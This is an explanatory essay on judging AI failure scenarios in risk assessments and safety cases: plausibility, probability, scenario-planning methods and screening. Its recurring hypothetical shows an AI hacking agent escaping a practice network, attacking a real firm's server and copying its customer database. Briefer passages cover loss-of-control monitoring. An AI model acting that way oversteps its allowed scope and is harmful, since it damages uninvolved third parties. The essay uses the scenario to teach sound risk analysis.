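# Plausible and Probable Failure Scenarios in AI Risk Assessments and Safety Cases

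## What it means for an AI failure to be possible, plausible or probable

An AI risk assessment studies the harm an AI system could do, so that someone can decide whether to train, test or release it. Most of the work concerns failure scenarios, which describe chains of events that run from a cause, through the system's behaviour or use, to a harm. In one invented scenario, a developer wants to know how good its new AI agent (a model that can run programs and take many steps on its own) is at hacking. A contractor builds a practice network with a fictional company on it but leaves a gateway to the internet open. The testers, unaware of this, tell the agent that nothing in the exercise connects to the internet. The agent fails to get into the fictional company's server, searches more widely and finds a server with a similar name on the open internet. It guesses an administrator's password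 and copies a customer database belonging to a real firm that knows nothing about the test.

To judge in advance whether an AI agent could escape a practice network and attack a real machine, an assessor has to ask whether each step could happen. The network would need a way out that nobody had noticed, and the agent would have to get past a weak password and be willing to attack a machine that only looks like its target. One good example of each step is substantial evidence that the failure could happen, and some steps have precedents. Misconfigured tests have already put models on the open internet, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). To judge how likely the failure is, the assessor needs counts, or a substitute for them, to estimate what share of such networks have a way out and in what share of those the agent gets out and finds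 something it can break into. A single past case proves that a practice network can have a way out, but it gives the assessor almost no idea whether one in ten does or one in ten thousand.

### Three words

A scenario is possible if neither logic nor present knowledge rules it out. Very little fails that test. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher of technology Alfred Nordmann orders the stages between the thinkable and the actual. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible because the idea contains no contradiction, but physics forbids it. Physics permits a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan, but no one could build it. Nordmann ranks what is feasible with today's money, law and infrastructure higher, and the plausible above that. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, as history shows, but they are not a plausible future for public transport in a modern city. An AI agent guessing a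 long encryption key at the first attempt is possible in the weak sense, but not worth planning for.

A scenario is plausible if we can give a credible causal account of it that fits present knowledge, whether or not anyone can say how likely it is. Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, require enough evidence to consider the scenario "occurrable". Nordmann considers a scenario plausible if we should not be terribly surprised if it came about. Both tests depend on what the assessor knows at the time, and Nordmann adds that the real world contains plenty that once looked implausible. Engineers make a similar distinction when choosing which accident to study. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, distinguish the worst accident that is physically possible, regardless of likelihood, from the worst one that an analyst finds reasonably believable.

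Assessments switch between two senses of "probable". In everyday speech, it means more likely than not. In risk analysis, a scenario can count as probable merely because someone can state its likelihood, however small, and compare it with the likelihoods of other scenarios.

A plausible scenario can have a low probability. Suppose the contractor has built 2,000 practice networks to one plan, and later scans found an open gateway on 20 of them. The assessor can then put the probability of the first link at about 1%, and that of the break-in lower still, because it needs several more things to go wrong. These estimates don't make the causal story any less credible. If the contractor were instead building its first network, and nobody had tested the agent before, the scenario would still be plausible, but the assessor could not justify any figure for its probability.

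### Risk as a list of triplets

Engineering courses still teach a definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario $s_i$ therefore comes with a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

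$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

With invented numbers, the list for the hacking test might begin like this.

| Scenario | Probability per test | Loss (US dollars) | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent probes an outside server but does not get in | 0.005 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Agent gets in and copies a database | 0.0005 | 100,000 | 50 |
| Agent gets in and knocks the firm offline | 0.00005 | 1,000,000 | 50 |
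| Anything else | ? | ? | ? |

The last column multiplies probability by consequence, which is how many people define risk. Kaplan and Garrick think this definition is misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In the table, it gives all three named rows the same value, although their losses differ. They prefer to keep each probability paired with its consequence and add up the probabilities from the most severe scenario downwards. Leaving aside the unknown row, the chance of losing at least 100,000 dollars is then 0.00055, and the chance of losing at least 10,000 is 0.00555. They call the plot of these sums against the size of the loss a risk curve. Each row is a category of scenarios. "Gets in and copies a database", for example, covers many different passwords, servers and databases. The analyst has to define the categories so that no event falls into two of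 them.

Kaplan and Garrick include the final row to answer an objection. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear power plants, had argued that the list of things that can go wrong is infinite while any analysis is finite, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agree that the list can't be completed, but they deny that this is a reason not to build reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. They add a catch-all category, scenario $N+1$, for everything not otherwise listed, so that the analyst can ask what probability it deserves. The analyst always has at least one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, or it would already have its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines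 how much weight that evidence should carry.

How much weight to give the catch-all row depends on how long the record is. An analyst can learn something about unlisted accidents from years of operation at many similar plants, but very little from three weeks with a new agent. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that admitting unknown outcomes exist does not stop them from surprising anyone. They want assessors to move as many scenarios as they can from the catch-all into named rows. That seems right, but assessors can still keep the catch-all row, which at least stops readers from taking the list as complete.

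### Two kinds of probability

The figure 0.0005 in the table could be a frequency, meaning the share of a long run of tests in which the break-in happens, or a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is that it will happen in this one test. Kaplan and Garrick reserve the word "probability" for degree of belief and use a basket of coupons to define it. If you draw one coupon from a well-mixed basket of 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000, your confidence that its number will be 632 or lower is defined as 0.632. If you later give a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow, a listener knows how confident you are, although the race will happen only once. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) also describes a definition based on betting. Under that definition, someone who assigns the break-in a probability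 of 0.01 is willing to pay one cent for a ticket that returns a dollar if it happens, and equally willing to pay 99 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it doesn't.

Probabilities of failure for a new technology are mostly degrees of belief rather than frequencies. Estimating a frequency requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question, and newer systems have fewer such cases. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies this argument to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Nothing like it has happened, so forecasters cannot calculate a rate from past cases. Astronomers can estimate the rate of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small collisions, but forecasters of AI extinction have no comparably reliable model and must rely on judgement.

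Their argument concerns extinction, and they grant that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. The hacking test has more of a reference class than extinction does. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) observes that ordinary computer intrusions are common enough to yield statistics, while uncertainty about most questions about future AI comes more from ignorance than from randomness. The break-in scenario involves both kinds of uncertainty. The contractor's records give a real frequency for open gateways, but what an untried agent does once it is through the gateway is a matter of judgement. If the counted frequency is 1% and the guessed probability is 10%, their product of 0.1% is also a guess.

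Kaplan and Garrick would not find this alarming. They hold that when data are short, one should use degrees of belief, and that two rational people with the same total information must arrive at the same number. The difficulty is that people rarely have the same total information. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a tournament on extinction risk in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another and still ended up orders of magnitude apart, with much of the gap traceable to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Those forecasters never shared all their background assumptions, so their disagreement doesn't refute the principle, but it does mean that an assessor can't count on the principle to produce agreement about AI.

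### The same 1%, twice

Suppose the assessor asks an engineer for two probabilities. The first is the chance that a network built to the standard plan has an open gateway. The engineer answers 1%, because 20 of the 2,000 builds had one. The second is the chance that the new agent will keep attacking an outside server after seeing signs that the server is real. The engineer again answers 1%, but nobody has tested this, so the estimate rests only on a minute's thought.

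The two answers are the same on paper, but they differ in what risk analysts call strength of knowledge, which is how good and how complete the evidence behind a probability is. Flage and colleagues write the probability of event $A$ given background knowledge $K$ as $P(A \mid K)$, and point out that $P(A \mid K_1)$ can equal $P(A \mid K_2)$ even when $K_1$ and $K_2$ are vastly different. For example, $K_1$ may include plentiful data, reliable models, experts who agree and only mild assumptions, while $K_2$ may have none of these.

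Suppose that in each case, two of the next fifty trials have bad results. If the engineer's records count as 2,000 observations, the first estimate rises from 1% to 22 in 2,050, or 1.07%. If the guess is worth about two observations, the same results raise the second estimate from 1% to nearly 4%, and any plan based on it would have to change.

Flage and colleagues want every assessment to report the background knowledge next to the probability, mainly because the person who assigns a probability is seldom the person who acts on it. An engineer knows when "1%" was a guess, but a board that sees only the number does not. Aven, in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, would call food safe only if the probabilities of bad outcomes are small enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough. Derbyshire and colleagues likewise warn against dismissing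 an extreme outcome because of its low probability when the evidence behind that probability is poor.

### Is plausibility a kind of probability?

Scholars of future scenarios have not agreed on what "plausible" means, according to Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, reviewed the competing definitions and concluded that plausibility is a measure of uncertainty that combines likelihood with a judgement of the strength of the supporting knowledge. They recommend stating both, with the likelihood given as an imprecise probability (a range instead of a point). An assessor who called the break-in plausible would then have to give both parts, perhaps as "between 0.01% and 1%, on weak knowledge".

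The rival view is that plausibility is a separate, qualitative judgement, useful where nobody can assign probabilities. On Nordmann's ladder, people first decide that a scenario deserves to be taken seriously, and only then ask how likely it is. The size of the harm doesn't settle the first decision either. Nordmann's example is the fear that a particle collider in Geneva might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, which remains implausible even though the stakes could not be higher. Many scenario planners, who write contrasting stories of the future for organisations to plan against, prefer plausibility because they think probability makes people rely too heavily on the past.

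In an experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues asked one group for extreme values that were still "probable" and another for extreme values that were still "plausible", and the answers did not differ significantly. They take this as support for Glette-Iversen and colleagues (Aven co-wrote both papers). The experiment tested how participants understand the two words, though, and assessors could still have good reason to distinguish them. The result is mostly a warning that readers may take "plausible" to mean "fairly likely".

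Lohn takes another meaning of "plausible" from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Say you have seen three of a die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. You have firm evidence of a star on one face in six, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Since two faces are blank, at most four could have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you go by the faces you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, which a single probability would hide. The drawback is that a scenario nobody has looked into, with no evidence for or against it, gets a Plausibility of 1, which in ordinary language is much closer to "possible" than to "plausible".

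The choice between the first two views matters most for a scenario with a sound causal account but no usable probability, like the untested agent on the first-time contractor's network. Under the proposal of Glette-Iversen and colleagues, the assessor might have to give a range of 0 to 50%, which is honest but nearly uninformative. Under the qualitative view, the assessor can call the scenario plausible, write down the causal account and move on to deciding what to do about it. That looks more workable, as long as the assessor isn't using "plausible" to avoid defending a likelihood they already have in mind.

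### Where the judgements end up

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases at AISI* (UK AI Security Institute, 2024) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator reads it and decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A case for the hacking test would claim that the agent cannot reach any outside system and cite a scan of the gateways as evidence. It would hold only for this network.

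A risk register lists identified risks, each with its likelihood, severity, owner and treatment (what the owner will do about it). A risk manager usually keeps the list, and the owners update their own entries. Senior managers and auditors read it to compare risks and decide where money and attention should go. One line might list the break-in as unlikely and severe, with the head of testing as its owner and an independent check of the network before each run as its treatment.

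A risk assessment or safety case can be spoiled by two opposite faults, omission and false precision. Omission means leaving out a scenario because it seemed too unlikely or because nobody could put a number on it. False precision means stating a likelihood more exactly than the evidence allows. "0.13% per test" looks like a measurement even when an engineer made it up, a habit Narayanan and Kapoor call "pseudo-quantification". A risk register template that requires a probability for every entry encourages both faults, since an assessor without a figure supported by evidence may either invent one or delete the row.

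## Generating failure scenarios with foresight methods

An assessor can judge only the failures that somebody has thought of. Incident records supply some, but a new AI agent has few incidents on record, and people who reason only from past incidents tend to expect future failures to resemble them. Military and business planners met this problem long before AI developers did. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), Herman Kahn and associates at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began planning with scenarios in the 1950s. The oil company Shell later adopted the practice. Scenario planners still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios.

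### From a question to four stories

Derbyshire and colleagues list the eight stages of Intuitive Logics, the closest thing to a standard method. A group usually works through the stages in a workshop that can last several days. Suppose the developer's staff apply them to the hacking test.

In stage 1 the group chooses a focal issue, such as whether next year's hacking tests could harm anyone outside the company. In stage 2 it lists the driving forces that affect the issue. These might include contractors' deadlines, the wording of the testers' instructions, what agents do when they get stuck, and how quickly anyone notices odd traffic. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin have the group sort its list under five headings: social, technological, economic, ecological and political.

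In stage 3, the group draws arrows from causes to effects and gathers the forces into clusters, each ending in one outcome. For example, deadlines affect how many checks contractors make, which affects how many networks have an unnoticed way out. The diagram is still neutral because the group has not decided whether the number of such networks will rise or fall.

The group first judges plausibility at stage 4, when it writes two versions of each cluster, one for each direction, leading to "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. If the developer plans 40 tests, the group might choose zero networks with a way out as one extreme and six as the other. Twenty would be worse, but the group leaves it out because no member finds it plausible. All the later stages build on these limits, so if the group sets them too close together, the worst failures will be missing from every story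 it writes.

In stage 5 the group ranks the clusters by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they would affect the focal issue, and keeps the top two. In stage 6 it crosses the two outcomes of one cluster with the two of the other to make a two-by-two matrix. In stage 7 it briefly describes each quadrant, and in stage 8 it expands each description into a narrative of how that future came about. After stage 7, the matrix for the hacking test might look like this.

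| | No network has a way out | Six of 40 networks have a way out |
|---|---|---|
| **Stuck agents stop and report** | The tests run as planned | Agents notice the internet connection and tell the testers |
| **Stuck agents attack anything resembling the target** | Agents attack the wrong machines, but only inside the practice network | An agent breaks into a real company |

A busy assessor would be most likely to overlook the bottom-left quadrant. In it, the year ends without an incident, but the agents would have attacked a real company if they could have reached one. A developer who counted only harms would conclude that its agents were well behaved.

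Wright and Goodwin finish by testing the organisation's plans against all four stories. Scanning every gateway before a test would prevent the break-in but would not change the agents' behaviour, so a developer relying on scans would be exposed again as soon as one failed.

Wright and Goodwin also see a weakness in keeping only two clusters, since different ones would have produced different stories. In the example, the group dropped the cluster on how quickly anyone notices odd traffic, and so missed a scenario in which an agent spends six weeks inside a stranger's system. The group's habits of thought also limit what it lists. Wright and Goodwin cite a study of Scottish textile producers who saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors, although the serious threat came from abroad. They think outside participants or an independent facilitator make uncomfortable possibilities harder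 to deny. That advice suits AI developers because their staff may know the model thoroughly without ever having met the contractor.

### Methods that start with probabilities

Other schools of scenario planning use numbers from the start. Crawford, a researcher at the University of Strathclyde, summarises reviews that class Intuitive Logics as based on plausibility, the French school *La Prospective* as based on preference, and trend-impact analysis and cross-impact analysis as based on probability.

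In trend-impact analysis, analysts extend a past trend into the future and list events that could change it. Experts estimate how likely each event is and how much it would shift the trend, and a computer combines the estimates into a range of outcomes. This method would suit the contractor's record of open gateways but not an untried agent, which has no past trend to extend.

In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the probability of each event on a list, and then how that probability would change if another event on the list happened. Suppose they give a 30% chance that the developer will stop having people watch its tests this year, a 10% chance that an agent will break into an outside company, and a 50% chance of a break-in if nobody is watching. These estimates are inconsistent, because the chance that both events happen is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, more than the 10% they gave for a break-in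 with or without people watching. The experts have to change at least one estimate, and they may learn something about the test by arguing over which one. Intuitive Logics has no comparable check, so a group can write four vivid stories without noticing that its beliefs conflict.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

Shell's planners used computer forecasts before they turned to scenarios, and in the 1970s they chose not to attach probabilities to the scenarios. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* draws its explanation from Michael Jefferson, Shell's former chief economist, who found that participants focused on the numbers and lost interest in examining futures that looked unlikely but could do great damage. One of Shell's scenarios described an oil crisis, and the company cut its refining capacity in time to gain an advantage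 over its rivals. A single success recounted by an insider is weak evidence for a method. Still, the concern about motivation is plausible, because an engineer who sees "0.05%" beside a scenario has an excuse to skip it.

According to Derbyshire, Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin's 2014 work traces the dispute to three "cultural clashes": between qualitative and quantitative researchers, between people who want to approximate prediction and people who think it impossible, and between those who regard scenario planning as an art and those who regard it as a science. If they are right, many planners choose a side by temperament and training. There are also arguments that don't depend on temperament, and Derbyshire finds the most developed ones in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle.

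Shackle replaced probability with potential surprise, which measures disbelief instead of belief. You place an outcome on his scale by asking how surprised you would be if it happened, given how you see the world now. Zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the top of the scale means it would astonish you. Shackle wanted a measure that, unlike probability, does not have to add up to 1 across rival outcomes.

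Suppose an assessor lists three ways the next incident in a hacking test could begin, and gives an open gateway a probability of 0.5, a mistyped target address 0.3 and a stolen password 0.2. A colleague then thinks of a fourth, a bug in the software that isolates the network, and gives it 0.1. The first three probabilities now have to shrink to a total of 0.9, perhaps to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, although nobody has learned anything new about them. On Shackle's scale, the assessor can give the bug its own degree of surprise without changing the others.

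Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category offers a way around this problem. If the assessor had reserved a probability of 0.1 for causes nobody had thought of, the bug's probability could have come out of that reserve. This works as long as the probabilities of newly identified causes fit within the reserve, though the assessor may have little basis for choosing its size. Shackle rejected such a category as only an admission that the list is incomplete, but that seems too harsh.

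Shackle's other argument against probabilities concerns what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances so much that nobody will face the same choice again. Such a decision happens only once, so there are no repeated trials from which to calculate a frequency. Publishing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download is an example, since the developer can't take them back. A contractor building its two-thousandth practice network, by contrast, has many similar cases from which to estimate a frequency. Assessors of AI risk face both situations, and Shackle's argument is much stronger in the first.

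To choose between plans, Shackle's decision-maker looks for the possible gain and the possible loss that most command attention under each plan. If $y(x)$ is the surprise attached to a loss of size $x$, this "focus loss" is the $x$ that maximises

$$\phi(x, y(x)),$$

where $\phi$ rises with the size of the loss and falls with the surprise. Stages 4 and 5 of Intuitive Logics similarly direct attention to extreme outcomes with a large impact, and Shackle himself wrote to Jefferson of an "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios. The drawback is that each plan ends up with a single focus loss. An assessor using the method cannot say whether a small breach every month would cost more in total than a rare catastrophe, which Kaplan and Garrick's list of triplets is designed to show.

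### What happened to the climate scenarios

Climate research offers a clear example of the argument for including probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately gave none of them a probability. In its next assessment, the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers couldn't tell whether 5.8°C was a remote or a serious possibility. Schneider argued that if experts didn't estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would guess them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so the kind of probability natural scientists get from repeated experiments doesn't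 apply.

Later events support Schneider's view. A set of emissions pathways that came into use around 2011 included a high-end one called RCP8.5. Its assumptions included a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Its developers did not offer it as a forecast, but many researchers used it as "business as usual", and readers took their results as a description of where the world was heading. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* urging their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one.

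RCP8.5 was given no probability, but people assumed one anyway. A plain statement that its developers thought it unlikely, repeated wherever the results appeared, might have been enough to prevent this without a figure such as 3%. Millett considers the argument "hardly closed". Derbyshire reports that Millett recommends choosing scenarios for plausibility and then assigning them subjective probabilities.

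*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars between lesser powers could increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It gives each pathway a likelihood in words and a separate confidence rating. For example, it rates the effects of AI-enabled coordination on the number, success rate and severity of attempts each as a "realistic possibility" with low confidence, because the mechanism is plausible but the evidence is thin. Giving both ratings makes a scenario harder to mistake for a forecast or to dismiss as having a near-zero probability.

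In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write and refine stories of AI catastrophe and another then assign the probabilities. They are responding to what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Analysts can't put a probability on an event that nobody has described. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer's price for an unprecedented disaster would still express a degree of belief.

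Dividing the work seems a good answer to Shell's problem, because the first group can invent scenarios without being discouraged by probabilities. But the second group then has the difficult job of estimating the probabilities of stories that other people have worked hard to make convincing.

### Why a better story is a less likely one

Adding a detail to a story can never raise its probability. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

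$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A),$$

because $P(B \mid A)$, the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens, is at most 1. This is the conjunction rule. "An agent breaks into an outside company" covers every way in which that could happen. "An agent finds a gateway that a contractor left open, mistakes a real firm for its target and guesses the administrator's password" covers one of them, so it must be less likely. It is also easier to believe, because each step seems to explain the next.

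At a 1982 congress in Istanbul, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether adding detail to a scenario makes professional forecasters judge it more likely, and they published the results the following year. The 115 participants worked for companies, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme answers) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension, although it cannot be more likely, because it includes the suspension.

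No forecaster gave contradictory answers, since each group saw only one version. Some of the first group may have failed to think of a reason for the two powers to break off relations, in which case their estimate of 0.14% was too low. The invasion gave the second group a reason. A scenario can help an assessor in the same way, by drawing attention to a route that makes a general kind of failure more likely than it had seemed. The higher estimate then applies to the general failure, and it is a mistake to assign it to the detailed story.

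Wright and Goodwin describe the same effect in scenario workshops. People who imagine a sequence of events come to think it more likely than the events' separate probabilities justify, especially if each event causes the next. Wright and Goodwin suggest writing several scenarios with different causal chains, so that people don't become too convinced of any one chain. They also say that any fully detailed scenario has an "infinitesimal" likelihood of happening exactly as written. The assessor should therefore reduce a scenario to a category, such as "agent gets into an outside system", before asking experts for a probability. This applies whether the experts estimate the category's probability directly or multiply the probabilities of its steps.

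### Evidence that a story could happen

If vividness is a poor guide, an assessor needs other grounds for calling a scenario plausible. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* proposes a set of indications that a scenario is "occurrable" and applies them to scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. It distinguishes plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability, which are easy to confuse with it. A scenario can be consistent without any evidence that it could happen. Mistaking a desirable scenario for a plausible one is a particular hazard for a developer, whose staff would like to believe that their agent stops when it should.

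Evidence for the break-in could come from a similar past event, current practice at another company, or a deliberate trial. For example, if there is no past incident in which agents attacked a machine that merely resembled their target, the developer can put a decoy on a sealed network and see whether agents attack it.

Derbyshire and colleagues drew four statements about plausibility from the research literature for a questionnaire. A plausible outcome is compatible with what you already know, its causes fit together coherently, it follows from an understandable and compelling story, and nothing might prevent it. A compelling story is what misled the forecasters in Istanbul. The last statement is probably the most useful to an engineer, because checking it means listing the barriers. For example, the outside firm might require a code from the administrator's phone as well as a password.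 The story then fails at its final step unless the agent can get past that check too.

### Asking for a surprise

All four statements tie a scenario to present knowledge, and Derbyshire and colleagues think this is a problem. If the word "plausible" keeps people close to what they know, the limits set at stage 4 will be too narrow. The researchers tested whether a different word would widen those limits.

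In 2021 they recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants received £3 for about 20 minutes. After a short training exercise, each saw diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths in England and of British house prices, along with the number of deaths in August 2021 (2,989) and the current median house price (£264,244). Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths the following February and for house prices the following August. Each participant was asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values, with the same word used for both subjects, and saw a simple diagram for one subject and a complex one for the other.

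The main measure was the range between the low and high values. These were the averages.

| Word in the question | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |

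Asking for "surprising" house prices roughly doubled the average range. The effect size was $d = 0.66$ against "plausible", meaning the two averages were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart, and 0.85 against "probable". For deaths, the effects were smaller, at 0.29 and 0.33, and less convincing. With the complex diagram, people asked for surprising values gave a slightly narrower average range than people asked for plausible ones. Surprising values had a wider average range only with the simple diagram, where the standard deviation was about three times the average, a sign that a few enormous answers had raised it. Diagram complexity had no significant effect of its own.

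The abstract reports no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable", but the experiment found this only for deaths ($p = 0.102$, the probability of a gap at least that large if the words had no effect). For house prices, "plausible" produced a somewhat wider range than "probable" ($d = 0.27$, $p = 0.039$). The published p-values fit one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them, to about 0.08 for the house-price comparison and about 0.06 for "surprising" against "plausible" on deaths. The large effect of "surprising" on house prices would still be clearly significant.

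The questionnaire at the end also complicates the claim that people treat the two words as synonyms. Participants rated how well 11 statements fitted the word they had worked with, and the researchers grouped statements that tended to get similar ratings. In the "surprising" group, the statements about probability and plausibility formed one cluster. In the "plausible" group they mostly formed two, one with "likely to happen" and "more likely to happen than not", and the other with coherent causes, a compelling story and the absence of obstacles. People can apparently tell the ideas apart when they think about plausibility directly, even if they give similar numbers.

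The participants did not have to be experts in epidemics or housing, and each worked alone online, whereas a real workshop brings informed people together for days. They also estimated quantities and did not have to invent new kinds of failure. An assessor who asks for a surprising number of open gateways may be told "fifteen" instead of "six", but the experiment did not test whether the same wording helps people think of new failures. It also did not test whether the wider ranges were better forecasts. Still, changing one word at stage 4 takes no extra work, and the assessor can check afterwards whether the more extreme answers have a credible cause.

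### Working backwards from the harm

Intuitive Logics works from causes to outcomes, so a team using it will miss a failure if nobody lists the force that leads to it. In a pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised among businesses, a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why.

The developer's team might begin with the statement "a real company's customer data was stolen during our test". An open gateway could explain the theft. Someone may also have put the company's real address on the target list, or switched on the internet for a software update and forgotten to switch it off. An outsider may have taken control of the agent. The two-by-two matrix leaves out the last three explanations because the group built it around gateways and the agents' own behaviour.

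Yes-or-no questions can make such a list systematic. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) start from the most extreme harm, the death of all or almost all humans, and first ask whether it was intended. If so, they divide the cases by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. Unintended deaths form a fifth category. Any such event must fall into at least one of the five, so an analyst can use them to notice when a category is empty, but not to judge whether the other categories contain enough scenarios.

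*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies the approach to AI policy. It starts from a hypothetical terrorist attack and examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. Co-author Stephen Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the group hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened anyway, to speed up an informed discussion that could prevent the next. They defined the event as a terrorism incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, using thresholds from frontier AI laws. Because the harm is defined in advance, nobody can later redefine it to suit the analysis.

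The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. The predictions describe how the first major attack will happen if there is one. A decade without a major attack would therefore neither confirm nor refute them, and they don't help an assessor estimate how likely an attack is. They are still more useful than a scenario alone, because an attack of a different kind would show that the paper's account of the danger was wrong.

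How much we can learn from a prediction depends on its wording. Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack using a closed model with good safeguards would count against this prediction. But after an attack, almost any safeguards that failed to stop it will look poor. The prediction can be tested fairly only if someone defines "poorly safeguarded" beforehand.

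The Belfer Center describes its two scenarios as "illustrative" and "hypothetical". Four days after the paper was published, Pazzanese introduced the interview by saying that the paper "games out probable scenarios". Anyone who publishes a detailed failure scenario should expect readers to treat it as probable too, and should state alongside it how likely they think it is, even if they can only write "we don't know".

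## Deciding which AI failure scenarios are plausible enough to assess

A few workshops can produce more failure scenarios than anyone has time to study. Suppose the developer's staff have written 120 scenarios about their hacking tests, and a proper study of one takes ten working days. Studying them all would take one person 1,200 working days, or about five years. The staff need a criterion for choosing which scenarios to study. Making this choice is called screening.

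Developers and regulators can't rank AI failure scenarios by probability times damage, because nobody has estimated the probabilities yet. They need a test that takes less work, and many use some form of plausibility. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that screening is necessary because a society trying to guard against every imaginable risk would run out of resources.

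A scenario that fails the test is not assigned a probability. It has no row of its own in Kaplan and Garrick's list, so anyone who adds up the named rows treats its probability as zero, although nobody has judged it to be zero. Screening mistakes are therefore harder to catch than bad estimates, because a reviewer first has to notice that a row is missing.

### What the developers require

In April 2026, Meta replaced its earlier safety framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The new framework covers a harmful outcome only if it meets four criteria. The outcome must be plausible, meaning that Meta's staff can identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one threat scenario on that pathway that they can simulate. It must be catastrophic. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale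 or cost with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. Finally, its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta leaves harms that fail a criterion, such as those that build up gradually, to its other safety processes.

Requiring a simulation makes this idea of plausibility narrower than the ordinary one, because a credible causal account isn't enough if nobody can build a test from it. The effect is clearest for loss of control, where Meta covers only two outcomes that it considers measurable: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta defers other threat models that it thinks may be just as important until researchers can assess them rigorously. It assumes that a loss of control would eventually lead to a catastrophe, and doesn't try to list the possible ones. That seems sensible, since staff can test whether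 a monitor works without predicting which catastrophe would follow if it failed.

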